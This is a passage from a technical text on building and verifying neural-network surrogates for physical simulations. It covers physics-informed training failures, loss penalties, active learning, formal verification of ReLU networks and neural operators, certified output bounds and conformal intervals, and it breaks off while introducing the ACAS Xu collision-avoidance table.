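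r(x) = 0.2π cos(10πx) + 0.1 sin(10πx)

which is 0.1 or −0.1 at every midpoint. This penalty therefore detects the fault that the slope penalty missed at the same ten points, because the equation ties each slope to the value there.

In 2021, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, showed that such networks can fail on very simple equations. One of these was convection, in which a pattern moves at speed β without changing shape:

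∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, with u(x, 0) = sin x

The exact solution is sin(x − βt). They trained a four-layer network for times from 0 to 1 and measured its relative error.

| β | Ordinary training | Gradual training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | |
| 10 | 1.1% | |
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

An error of 96% is hardly better than the 100% error from predicting zero everywhere. Zero also satisfies the convection equation exactly and fails only to match the initial condition.

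Krishnapriyan and colleagues traced the failure to the optimisation. They plotted the loss around the trained weights and found a smooth surface at β = 1 but a rugged one at higher β, where the optimiser stopped at a high loss. Raising λ made the surface more rugged, while lowering it made the surface smoother but left a network that satisfied the equation poorly. Tuning λ changed the error but did not fix the failure.

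The first remedy, curriculum training, trains the network at a low β and then raises β in small steps, starting each step from the weights learned in the previous one. The same network then reached the errors in the last column of the table, so it was already large enough. The second remedy trains on one short stretch of time after another, using the predicted state at the end of each stretch as the initial state for the next. On a reaction-diffusion equation, this cut the error from 94% to about 2.4% in one typical case.

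Newer designs are more reliable, but the plain PINN still fails often. *Physics-Informed Hemodynamic Modeling for Data-Free Prediction and Sparse-Data Assimilation* (2026) compares a plain PINN with a modified one on 100 synthetic blood-flow cases. The plain PINN brought the residual loss below a fixed threshold in 52 cases and the modified one in 98. The modified PINN also had smaller errors in flow and pressure drop. Other recent methods adjust the weights of the loss terms during training, or train in stages, so that the data and physics gradients conflict less.

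### When a small residual means a small error

For the conversion curve, write e = g − f for the error. Subtracting the equation for f from the definition of the residual gives

e′ = −5e + r

The term −5e damps any error. If the surrogate starts correctly and its residual never exceeds ε in size, its error never exceeds ε/5. A residual below 0.005 over the whole interval would keep the error below 0.001. The output would then stay below 0.995 and its slope, 5(1 − g) + r, above 0.02, so it would meet both lines of the specification. Training does not guarantee this limit, because it only lowers the average squared residual at the penalty points.

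An unstable equation amplifies errors instead. Consider a reaction that speeds itself up, as in ignition:

u′ = 10u(1 − u), with u(0) = 0.0001

The true solution reaches 0.69 at time 1. A surrogate that always returns zero has a residual of zero and a starting error of 0.0001. If the loss squares the starting error, the total loss is 10⁻⁸, even though the surrogate misses the ignition.

The convection equation in the 2021 study does not amplify errors in this way. The error can grow no faster than the largest residual, so a surrogate with the correct initial condition and a tiny residual everywhere would have been accurate. The high final loss showed that training had failed, whereas the loss in the ignition example does not reveal the problem.

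### Blood flow: a penalty as a finishing step

*Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling* (Romor, Schussnig and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that the timing of a physics penalty matters. The researchers trained surrogates to predict blood velocity in the aorta at the peak of the heartbeat, using simulations of 4,560 artificial aorta shapes for training and 100 for testing. Their penalty was the relative squared residual of the Navier–Stokes equations, and they compared a weight of 1 with no penalty.

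The penalty improved accuracy slightly with 50 training shapes and made almost no difference with 500. Each training step took three to five times as long, although Romor and colleagues had not yet optimised the program for speed.

The penalty worked much better when applied after ordinary training. A small network, trained on the residual alone, corrected the output of the best surrogate, which had been trained on all 4,560 shapes and then frozen. Training the small network for ten passes through the data took 12.4 hours and gave a lower test error than 100 passes of fine-tuning without the penalty, which took 14.8 hours.

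This residual does not constrain the surrogate between its samples. Computing it requires the velocity, the velocity's rate of change and the pressure, but the surrogate predicts only the velocity at a single moment. Romor and colleagues took the other two from the reference solution, so they could compute the penalty only for shapes they had already simulated. A surrogate that predicted pressure and velocity over the whole heartbeat could be penalized on new shapes too.

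### Entropy penalties in reactors

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the rate of entropy production can never be negative, so a loss term can penalize surrogates of chemical reactors and combustion for violating this condition. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Entropy Prediction in Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) applies the condition to a stirred reactor with a cooling jacket, where entropy comes from the reaction and from heat flow between the contents and the jacket.

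Penalising only the total can hide a violation. Suppose a surrogate predicts that 1,000 W flows from the jacket at 300 K into the contents at 350 K. Heat does not flow from cold to hot by itself, and the entropy production of this flow is

1,000/350 − 1,000/300 ≈ −0.48 W/K

If the reaction produces 2 W/K, the total is still positive, so the penalty is zero. The builder has to penalise the two parts separately.

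Training with such a penalty doesn't establish how a surrogate will behave inside a flow solver. In *AI-Powered Surrogate Modelling for Multiscale Combustion*, Shateri, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that a combustion surrogate must stay stable there under the solver's feedback, keep species fractions positive and remain consistent in energy. A penalty on each separate prediction can help with positivity and energy consistency, but stability can only be tested by running the surrogate in the solver. A builder may reasonably prefer a surrogate with a slightly higher test error if it stays stable in that run.

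### Charging more for unsafe errors

Squared error treats errors in both directions alike, but users often do not. If a beam survives for 20 minutes less than predicted, people may die, whereas 20 minutes more does no harm. Poudel and Kandel used the asymmetric loss

w · (g − f)², with w = 0.8 if g > f and w = 0.2 otherwise

which makes an over-prediction four times as costly as an equal under-prediction. Suppose two beams look identical to the surrogate but survive for 60 and 120 minutes. Ordinary squared error is smallest at 90 minutes, and the asymmetric loss at 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 120 = 72. The safety margin is therefore larger where the outcomes vary more.

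The margin disappears if the network fits every sample exactly. On the conversion curve, the asymmetric loss at the eleven samples is zero for any choice of weights, so it has no effect on the overshoot between them.

In the fire study, the network with both penalties and the asymmetric loss under-predicted by 11.8 minutes on average. It over-predicted for 30.2% of test beams, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary network. R² fell from 0.870 to 0.797, almost entirely because of the asymmetric loss. The worst over-prediction was about 262 minutes for both networks. The average asymmetric loss on the test beams did not clearly improve, because the under-predictions were larger.

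The result was better on 50 real furnace tests. With inputs clipped to the training range, the worst over-prediction was 31.7 minutes, compared with 210.2 for the ordinary network. An asymmetric loss can therefore make unsafe errors less common, but someone who needs a limit on how large those errors can be has to establish it separately.

### Choosing λ

The effect of a given λ depends on the units. Measuring time in minutes instead of seconds makes every slope of a conversion surrogate 60 times larger and a squared slope penalty 3,600 times larger. Poudel and Kandel found that one unscaled term dominated their training. After rescaling all terms to similar sizes, they used weights between 0.05 and 0.3.

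A practical method is to train with several values of λ, each ten times the last, and record the test error and the violation rate at new points. The smallest λ that brings violations within the tolerance is usually best. If none does so at an acceptable test error, the specification may contradict the data, or the property may need a hard constraint, as in the climate comparison, where a penalty with 99% of the weight still left an imbalance.

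The measure used to choose the weights should reflect how people will use the surrogate. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Machine Learning Potentials What They are Needed for*, trained potentials for glycine, a small molecule with eight stable shapes. They gave high-energy training structures less weight and chose how steeply the weight fell with energy by checking the energies of the eight shapes. The table gives averages over five networks, in kcal/mol.

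| Measure | Equal weights | Chosen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test RMSE | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Error in the eight stable shapes | 0.079 | 0.023 |
| Error in 15 transition states | 0.19 | 0.055 |

Choosing by test error would have favoured the worse potential. The transition states are the fairest comparison, because Ge and colleagues did not use them to choose the weights.

### Adding data where models disagree

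In active learning, the builder uses the current surrogate to decide where to run the reference next. A common method is to train a committee of surrogates, find the inputs where their predictions differ most, run the reference there and retrain.

Disagreement is a good guide when it follows the true error. In *Hyperactive Learning for Data-Driven Interatomic Potentials*, van der Oord, Sachs and colleagues (2022) tested this on 489 arrangements of silicon atoms with known reference results. They repeatedly added the arrangement with the largest relative disagreement in its forces to the training data. The error fell much faster than with random choices, and about 5% of the data was enough to reproduce the main properties of the crystal.

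Ordinary simulations seldom reach the arrangements that a potential predicts badly, so waiting for one can take very long. Van der Oord and colleagues instead ran the simulation on an altered energy,

E − τσ

where E is the predicted energy, σ is the committee's disagreement about it and τ sets the strength of the bias. Subtracting τσ makes uncertain arrangements look more stable, so the simulation moves towards them. If σ is 0.2 eV at the top of a barrier and close to zero in the valley, then τ = 1 lowers the barrier by 0.2 eV. At room temperature, the simulation then visits the top roughly 2,000 times as often. If τ is too large, the simulation wanders into arrangements with absurdly high energies.

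The simulation stops for a new reference calculation when the forces become too uncertain. For each atom i, the measure is

fᵢ = (average distance of the committee's forces from their mean) / (size of the mean force + ε)

where ε, often 0.2 eV/Å, prevents division by a number near zero. Using this approach, van der Oord and colleagues built a dataset of only 88 arrangements for an aluminium-silicon alloy, and the resulting potential predicted its melting temperature accurately.

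The stopping rule can miss some failures. It divides each atom's exp(fᵢ) by the sum over all atoms and stops the simulation when one atom's share exceeds 0.5, which avoids tuning a threshold for each material. But if all 32 atoms are equally uncertain, each has a share of 1/32, and the simulation continues however large the uncertainty is. A second threshold on fᵢ itself would detect this case. Neither threshold detects an error that all committee members share.

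Active learning does not always beat random sampling. Romor and colleagues doubled the training set of their aorta surrogate, starting from 100, 200 or 400 shapes, and none of the seven selection methods they tried beat random choice on the test shapes. Starting from 100 shapes, adding the 100 with the largest errors raised the average relative error by 3.6 percentage points, while random choice lowered it by about one point. Selecting the largest errors had filled the small training set with unusual shapes.

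With 2,000 shapes to start from, several methods of choosing new shapes did better than random choice, but the gains were tiny. The best improvement from any batch of 100 new shapes was 0.06 percentage points, and the surrogate's average error was around 2.5% when trained on all the shapes. Choosing shapes by committee disagreement helped less with each round.

Selecting training samples also cannot supply inputs that the candidate pool lacks. The typical velocity error was about 2% on the artificial aortas, but 69% on a set of aortas with a narrowing called coarctation and 183% on shapes from a public collection of vascular models. To fix such errors, the builder has to include a wider range of shapes in the pool.

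In combustion, widening the training data by drawing each input independently at random mostly gives mixtures that no flame contains, because temperature and species concentrations are closely linked. *Thermochemically Constrained Multiscale Laplace Neural Operator to Learn Stiff Chemical Kinetics* (2026) uses a generative model to produce new training states from flame data while preserving these links. This makes better use of the reference runs, but a generator trained on flames may leave out the unusual states that a closed-loop run reaches as it drifts.

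### Retraining on counterexamples

Active learning looks for inputs where the surrogate may be inaccurate. A builder can also search for inputs where the surrogate breaks the specification. The builder can run the reference at each of these inputs to get a new training sample, and can also add the input to the penalty points, which requires no reference run if the property involves only g.

The glycine dataset has 70,099 structures, most of them from simulated molecular motion. Its builders then ran diffusion Monte Carlo, a quantum simulation that samples strongly distorted molecules, found holes in the fitted energy, and added reference energies to fill them. Ge and colleagues later tested their own potential with the same kind of simulation, and it passed. This test is much harder than one on a random split of the data, but it covers only the distortions that the simulation reaches.

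A search for outputs above 1 on the conversion curve finds one at x = 0.85, where the reference value is 0.986. Adding that sample forces the retrained surrogate's output down there, but it does not require any change on the first two falling stretches, where the output never exceeds 1. The builder has to search separately for violations of each requirement in the specification.

Retraining can also create new violations, as it did in the molecular potentials that gained false minima after training on path data. Builders should therefore keep all old counterexamples as a permanent test and repeat the full search after each round of retraining.

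The number of rounds can become impractically large. Suppose violations are spread over a six-dimensional input box, and each new sample corrects a region one tenth as wide as the box in every direction. Covering the box could take a million counterexamples. A hard constraint is a better remedy when violations keep appearing in new places.

### When to stop adding data

To measure accuracy, the builder should keep a random test set that the selection method never draws from, because selected points are unusually difficult and would distort the average error. The builder can reasonably stop adding data when a new batch reduces this test error by less than the user would notice, or by no more than a random batch would. Low disagreement within the committee is not enough reason to stop.

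When a search finds no violations of the specification, the strength of that evidence depends on how the search was done. After n random tests of the final surrogate at new inputs with no violations, the 3/n rule puts the share of violating inputs below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A gradient search finds the worst violations more efficiently, but it can stop at a local optimum and gives no such bound. If the specification has to hold at every input, the builder needs a proof that covers the whole region.

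## Checking whole input regions and single answers

A builder can check a finished surrogate in four ways. Random tests take the least computation and give the weakest evidence, while exact solvers take the most and give the strongest. The checks differ most in what the builder can conclude when they find no violation.

| Check | It reports a violation | It reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | The violation is real | At most about 3/n of inputs violate the specification, with 95% confidence |
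| Gradient search | The violation is real | None was within reach of the starting points |
| Bounds on the output | It may be a false alarm | Proof for the whole region |
| Exact solver | The violation is real | Proof, provided the solver finished |

### Gradient search

A gradient search starts at a random input and changes it in small steps that increase c, the size of the violation. It works like training, except that the optimiser changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. If a step takes the input outside the input region, the program moves it back to the nearest allowed point.

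A search for outputs above 1 on the conversion curve climbs to the nearest peak. The peaks lie at x = 0.476, 0.660, 0.854 and 1, and only the third exceeds 1. A search reaches it from any start between 0.744 and 0.948, so one random start finds a violation 20% of the time, compared with 5% for one random test. Ten starts find one 90% of the time, compared with 40% for ten random tests. Each start needs many evaluations, so random tests are good enough here. The search is more useful with many inputs, where the violating region may fill a millionth of the box but the search can follow the slope to it from much further away.

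In the other 10% of cases, all ten searches end at harmless peaks, which provides almost no information about the rest of the interval. Climbing from ten random starting points guarantees no more than testing those ten points alone.

### Interval bounds

A program can cover every input in a region at once by passing a box, which is a range for each input, through the network instead of a single point. It replaces each number in the calculation with an interval guaranteed to contain it. For the lower end of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the upper end. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so the program applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval.

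Take the small network

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x)

for x between 0 and 1. The steps are:

- 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(2x − 1) lies in [0, 1].
- 1 − 2x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(1 − 2x) lies in [0, 1].
- g(x) therefore lies in [1 − 1 − 1, 1 − 0 − 0] = [−1, 1].

The graph of g is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0, so its true range is [0, 1]. If the specification requires g ≥ 0, the surrogate is admissible, but the interval result doesn't prove it. Interval arithmetic bounds the two ReLUs separately, without using the fact that they share the same x. The lower bound of −1 would need both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, but the first equals 1 at x = 1 and the second at x = 0.

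Splitting the interval at 0.5 fixes this. On [0, 0.5], the first ReLU is always zero and the second lies in [0, 1], so g lies in [0, 1]. On [0.5, 1], the second ReLU is always zero and the first lies in [0, 1], so g again lies in [0, 1]. Combining the two halves gives the true range of g, [0, 1].

The split doesn't have to be at the kink. Splitting at 0.4 bounds g within [0, 0.8] on the left part and [−0.2, 1] on the right. Splitting the right part again at 0.7 gives [0.4, 1] and [0, 0.6], which completes the proof that g is never negative. With many inputs, however, splitting takes a lot of computation, since halving a six-dimensional box in every direction produces 64 boxes.

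### Linear bounds and branching

Linear bounds keep track of the shared x. If the sum s that enters a ReLU can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, the ReLU lies between two straight lines:

αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For the tent, the upper lines of the two ReLUs are x and 1 − x. Hence

g(x) ≥ 1 − x − (1 − x) = 0

for every x in [0, 1]. The two x terms cancel, and the proof needs no split.

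Lines are not always enough. The network

h(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(4x − 3)

is zero up to x = 0.5, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.75 and returns to zero at x = 1. The first ReLU is at least α(2x − 1) and the second is at most x, so h(x) ≥ α(2x − 1) − x. The best choice is α = ½, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. The true minimum is 0.

Branching closes this gap by splitting on whether a ReLU is off or on, instead of on an input, and these two cases cover every input. If the second ReLU is off, h(x) = ReLU(2x − 1), which is never negative. If it is on, x is at least 0.75, so the first ReLU is also on and h(x) = 2 − 2x, which is at least 0.

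Branch and bound repeats this step. The program keeps a list of unresolved cases and computes a bound for each. It removes a case if the bound proves the property, stops if it finds a real counterexample, and otherwise splits the case in two. When the list is empty, the program has proved the property for the whole region.

The program α,β-CROWN won this year's neural network verification contest, as reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, tightens the bounds by adjusting α with gradient ascent, and branches where they are still too loose. For smaller networks, it can also use a mixed-integer solver, which represents the state of each ReLU with a 0-or-1 variable.

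### Exact solvers and their worst case

Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and linear inequalities describe the inputs that produce that on/off pattern. Standard software can then quickly find the worst output for the pattern by solving a linear program. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision avoidance networks of that size, when earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Their solver starts with values that may break some of the network's equations and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs are not enough. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) points out that this procedure is a special case of branch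 and bound.

No known method avoids the exponential growth in every case, because finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the right activation pattern, a single linear program can quickly find a violating input. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a ReLU network can encode any Boolean satisfiability problem, and Boolean satisfiability is itself NP-complete.

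Wurm gives a compact construction. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each with three conditions of which at least one must hold. For a variable with input z, the expression

2 ReLU(z − ½) − 2 ReLU(z − 1)

is 0 for z up to ½ and 1 for z of 1 or more, so it represents "yes". A mirrored pair of units represents "no". For each clause, two more units add up its three conditions and cap the sum at 1, and the network's output is the total over all clauses.

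When every input is 0 or 1, the network's output is the number of clauses that hold. Wurm proves that an input with values between 0 and 1 never gives a higher output than the 0-or-1 input it rounds to. With m clauses, the specification "the output stays below m" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A method that checked every ReLU network quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs a network of only 1,201 units.

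This is a worst case, and many networks are easier to check. On a small box, many ReLUs stay on or stay off across the whole box, so the solver has to split only the others. Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore or discard many ReLUs during the search, which reduced the size of the search by a factor of ten or more.

### Rounding and pairs of inputs

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but networks run on rounded numbers. The tent function touches zero at both ends, where a tiny rounding error could make the output negative even though the proof is correct. A builder can allow for this with a small positive tolerance in the specification. If the surrogate's true minimum is well above zero, the builder can also prove a stricter property, such as g ≥ 0.001.

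The verification competition had the same problem, because earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance. One program could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues changed the rule in 2026. A counterexample now overturns another program's proof only if its input lies exactly inside the region and its output, computed with one fixed version of the software, breaks the property with no tolerance.

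A new file format for specifications allows several networks in one specification, so it can express a property that applies the same network twice, such as monotonicity. The old format could not do this. The programs do not yet support all of the new format.

### Two corners for a monotone network

A network that is monotone by construction needs none of this machinery. The two-evaluation check from the conversion curve also works on a box with any number of inputs. Suppose the box runs from a lowest corner a to a highest corner b, and g never falls when any input rises. Every x in the box satisfies a ≤ x ≤ b in each input, so

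g(a) ≤ g(x) ≤ g(b)

and both limits are actual outputs, so they give the exact range.

If the output falls as some inputs rise, the builder swaps the lower and upper ends of those inputs' ranges. For a beam whose predicted survival time in a fire rises with insulation thickness and falls with load, the shortest predicted time in the box occurs at the thinnest insulation and the heaviest load. If the output is monotone in only some inputs, the builder can fix those inputs at the worst ends of their ranges and use bounds or an exact solver for the rest.

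Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, apply the idea to closed loops. They consider systems in which raising any part of the current state never lowers any part of the next one, and in which raising a value never makes an unsafe state safe. They train a monotone network B that scores how dangerous a state is, then check three conditions for thresholds γ ≤ δ < η:

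1. B is at most γ at the highest corner of every box of starting states.
2. B is at least η at the lowest corner of every box of unsafe states.
3. For every box, if B is at most δ at the lowest corner, then B is at most δ one step after the highest corner.

The third condition covers every state in the box. If a state in the box scores at most δ, so does the lowest corner, and that state's successor scores no more than the highest corner's successor. A run whose score starts below γ can therefore never score above δ or reach an unsafe state.

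Alavi and colleagues proved in this way that traffic density on a simulated freeway with 1,000 sections stays below a limit. They used a version of the conditions that covers several steps ahead. The proof took 151,001 simulator calls and about nine minutes, whereas a grid with only two values per section would have needed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points. It assumes that the simulator is monotone. If training fails to satisfy the conditions, the result is inconclusive.

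### Exact checks of small Fourier neural operators

In *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (May 2026), Baheri and Laguna Peralta applied Z3, a general-purpose exact solver, to neural operators that predict how the concentration of a substance changes as it drifts, spreads and decays on a ring. On a fixed grid with fixed weights, the Fourier step of such an operator is linear, because it multiplies each wave by a constant. They computed the matrix of this step by feeding in one unit vector at a time, which let them write the whole surrogate as an ordinary ReLU network and pass it to Z3.

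The ten models tested had 85 to 117 parameters and used grids of 8, 16 or 32 points. Six were entirely linear and four had one layer of ReLUs. The inputs covered every concentration profile with values between 0 and 5 that did not change too abruptly from one grid point to the next. The first property required that the mass, meaning the average concentration, not grow by more than 0.05. The second required that no output be negative if every input value is at least 0.1.

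| Property | Models | Proofs | Counterexamples | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 6 linear | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Mass | 4 with ReLUs | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Positivity | 6 linear | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Positivity | 4 with ReLUs | 0 | 1 | 3 |

All ten models could create mass, and the counterexamples raised the average concentration by 0.12 to 0.64. For positivity, the solver produced two proofs, five counterexamples and three timeouts. Both proofs are for linear models, for which the solver doesn't have to split any ReLUs.

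Baheri and Laguna Peralta compared the solver with two simpler methods, a gradient search with ten starts of 100 steps each and a set of 5,000 random tests. On seven of the ten models, the solver found the largest increase in mass. The violations it found were 1.1 to 1.6 times as large as those from gradient search and 1.2 to 2.5 times as large as those from random tests.

Gradient search found negative outputs, which violate positivity, in all four models with ReLUs, the lowest being −0.577. The solver found a violation in only one of them, of −0.063, and timed out on the other three, even though they also had violations. A builder should therefore treat a property as unchecked after a timeout, and should run gradient search first because it is quicker.

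A shortcut for larger grids replaces the Fourier step with the constant output it gives for one reference input. With this change, the solver proved positivity for all eight models tested, within 2.2 seconds each, but the proofs apply to the altered function, not the surrogate. One of the four mass violations it reported disappeared when tested on the original model.

Production models are far larger than the ten that Baheri and Laguna Peralta studied. A typical production model has at least 128 grid points and 32 channels, so the matrix for each Fourier step has at least 4,096 rows and columns, or about 17 million entries. The largest matrix among the ten models had 64 rows and columns, or 4,096 entries. Baheri and Laguna Peralta also trained only the last layer, by least squares on 500 samples, and kept the earlier layers fixed. The violations in all ten models therefore don't indicate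 how often fully trained operators create mass. A specialised verifier such as α,β-CROWN might handle larger models once the Fourier step is in matrix form, but the study did not test this.

### Bounds for larger operators

Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, extended interval and linear bounds to much larger operators in November 2026. They begin with a weakness of checks on a fixed grid. On eight equally spaced points, the input functions

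sin(2πx) and sin(2πx) + 0.1 (1 − cos(16πx))

have identical values, so a check on those points treats them as the same input. Yet a simple operator that averages its input gives outputs that differ by 0.1 everywhere. The extra wave disappears at the grid points, like the sine in the conversion curve.

The method bounds both the values and the slope of the output function, so the result also holds between grid points. It also bounds the error from replacing each integral in the network with a sum. The method supports four guarantees.

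A certificate can bound a model's highest output across an area for one fixed input. This has been done for a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. For one starting state, the certificate proves that the model's six-hour forecast for 15 July 2023 does not exceed 47.240 °C anywhere in California. The highest value found by sampling the forecast was 47.194 °C, so the bound is tight. The proof took 3.64 hours on one graphics processor. The certificate covers the gaps between grid points but no other starting state. It does not compare the forecast with the actual weather, so a model that always makes heatwaves too cool could receive an equally tight certificate.

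Hsiang and colleagues bounded the spread of outputs from a small operator that solves the one-dimensional Poisson equation. They let the input vary by up to 0.001 at each point and limited its slope. The interval bounds were 56 times as wide as the spread observed in random samples and took half a second to compute. The linear bounds were 4.9 times as wide and took half an hour. The bounds loosen exponentially with the number of layers, so Hsiang and colleagues did not attempt this guarantee for the eight-layer weather model.

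One paper bounded the residual for a single input at every point, instead of averaging it over penalty points, and tracked it while an operator for a chaotic equation ran on its own output. It stayed below 10 for eight steps, then jumped to around 100,000 between steps 9 and 11, although the size of the predicted field still looked moderate.

**The error of the solution, for one input.** This combines the residual with a stability estimate for the equation. For the Poisson equation −u″ = a on an interval of length 1, an error whose second derivative never exceeds ε, and which vanishes at both ends, is at most ε/8. If the output is also off by at most δ at the ends, the total error is at most

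ε/8 + δ

With ε = 0.1105, the guaranteed upper bound on the error was 0.0162, and the actual error was 0.0031. For the Helmholtz equation near resonance, the guaranteed bound was 18.0 and the actual error was 0.0007. The residual bound was tight in both cases, but near resonance a small residual can produce a huge error, so the error bound has to be large enough to cover that possibility.

None of the four guarantees covers conservation laws, which Hsiang and colleagues leave for later work. Their bounds also do not yet account for rounding errors in the network's arithmetic.

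### Enclosing a single answer

For some physical problems, a predicted field can be used to calculate upper and lower bounds on the true quantity, even if the field is wrong. A user who needs one reliable number therefore doesn't have to prove anything about the whole network.

In a small example circuit, a 1 Ω resistor leads to a junction, from which two parallel resistors of 2 Ω and 6 Ω lead to ground. The parallel pair is equivalent to 1.5 Ω, so the total resistance R is 2.5 Ω. Suppose a surrogate's prediction of the circuit's state is slightly wrong.

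With 1 V across the circuit, the true junction voltage is 0.6 V, but the surrogate predicts 0.5 V. The power that this guess implies is

0.5²/1 + 0.5²/2 + 0.5²/6 ≈ 0.417 W

The true voltages use the least power, 1/R, of all voltages with the correct values at the two ends. So 1/R ≤ 0.417, which gives R ≥ 2.4 Ω.

With a current of 1 A, 75% truly flows through the 2 Ω resistor, but the surrogate predicts 70%. The implied power is

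1 × 1² + 2 × 0.7² + 6 × 0.3² = 2.52 W

The true currents also use the least power of all currents that conserve charge at the junction. That power equals R, so R ≤ 2.52 Ω.

The prediction therefore proves that R lies between 2.4 and 2.52 Ω. A worse prediction would have given a wider interval that still contained 2.5 Ω. Checking the result requires the circuit diagram and the predicted values, but not the network's weights or the true solution. The prediction must have the right end voltages and conserve charge exactly, and both conditions are easy to verify.

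### Certified impedances

*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) applies the same two principles to the electrical impedance between ground and a metal electrode that touches heart muscle under blood. The surrogate predicts the voltage and current throughout the tissue. A separate program confirms that the boundary voltages are exact and that the current conserves charge, then computes the two power integrals with strict limits on rounding.

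The networks predict a few coefficients, which multiply fixed patterns extracted from earlier solutions. One network takes the ratio of the two conductivities as input, and a second also takes the length of the electrode. The upper and lower bounds on the impedance were at most 0.002% apart in 18 tests inside the training range, and between 0.27% and 25% apart in 14 tests outside it. The true impedance lay between the bounds in all 32 tests.

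A user can accept an answer whose bounds are close enough and send the others to the reference, without having to judge whether the input resembles the training data. Dovelos's first network also predicted the impedance directly as a single number. That number was wrong by up to 0.9% inside the training range and fell outside the bounds in every test. The impedance computed from the predicted voltages was far more accurate.

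The check compares the answer with the written physics instead of the training data, so it can also expose a faulty reference solver. Dovelos introduced five one-line bugs into a correct solver. One insulated a boundary instead of grounding it, which changed the impedance by only 0.2%. All five versions converged smoothly as the grid became finer, which engineers usually take as a good sign, but the checker caught them all. A surrogate trained on the output of such a solver could have a very low test error despite the bug.

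Small errors in predicted values do not guarantee useful bounds. Dovelos trained a Fourier neural operator that predicted the voltage at every grid point, with a median error of 0.36 mV on a 1 V field. Its intervals were valid but more than 1,000 times as wide as the impedance. The power depends on the slope of the voltage, and near the electrode's corners the grid cells are only one nanometre thick. An error that changes by 0.1 mV across such a cell creates a false field of 100,000 volts per metre. Training on the power of the error made the intervals about ten times narrower, but they were still too wide to be useful.

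Certifying every answer also limits the speedup over the solver to about 7 to 25 times. A prediction takes about a millisecond, but its check takes about a second, which is 4% to 15% of the solver's time.

The two power principles hold for steady, linear problems of this type. Dovelos expects similar bounds for a conductivity that increases with the field, but did not test them. The bounds also assume the stated conductivities and geometry, so they cannot show whether these describe a real heart.

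### What a conformal interval covers

Most surrogates have no such physical bounds, and builders often attach a statistical error bar instead. Conformal prediction is a popular method because it assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, describe the basic recipe:

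1. Keep n cases with known answers out of training, and compute the size of the surrogate's error on each.
2. For 90% coverage, sort the errors and take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
3. Report every new prediction as g(x) ± q.

With n = 20, q is the 19th smallest error. The guarantee assumes that the new case and the 20 calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. The interval contains the truth if the new error takes one of the first 19 places, which has a probability of 19/21, or 90.5%.

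This probability is an average over new cases and over calibration sets, but a builder has only one calibration set, and its actual coverage can be well below the average. With 20 calibration cases, coverage is below 90% for 39% of sets and below 80% for 7%. With 1,000 cases, it nearly always lies between 88% and 92%. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues therefore propose a guarantee for the builder's own calibrated model. The simplest version takes the largest calibration error as q. For at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, 0.9ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which requires at least 29 calibration cases.

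Even perfect calibration does not guarantee coverage at a particular input. On the conversion curve, a very large set of random calibration cases gives q = 0.0198, just below the maximum error of 0.02. The interval g(x) ± q then contains the true conversion at exactly 90% of inputs. It misses at the other 10%, which form ten strips, each 0.01 wide, around x = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. An optimiser that searches for the highest conversion selects x = 0.854, which lies in one of these strips.

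The guarantee also doesn't hold for inputs unlike the calibration cases. Dovelos computed 90% conformal intervals for the same impedance predictions. The intervals contained the true value in 17 of the 18 tests inside the training range and in none of the 14 outside it, where the errors were at least nine times as large as q.

A builder who knows that errors vary across the input region can calibrate each part separately. The coverage then holds on average within each part, but every part needs enough reference runs. If the calibration sets are small, coverage will again vary from one set to another. On the conversion curve, the parts would have to be as narrow as the strips to show where the intervals fail.

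## Aircraft collision avoidance tables replaced by networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from a nearby aircraft, called the intruder. It chooses among five advisories, so its specification consists of logical rules instead of bounds or balances. The neural surrogate replaces a table with a finite number of entries, so a tester can check it against every entry, which is impossible for most simulations.

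### The table

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the aircraft and the intruder |
| τ | Time until the two lose their vertical separation |
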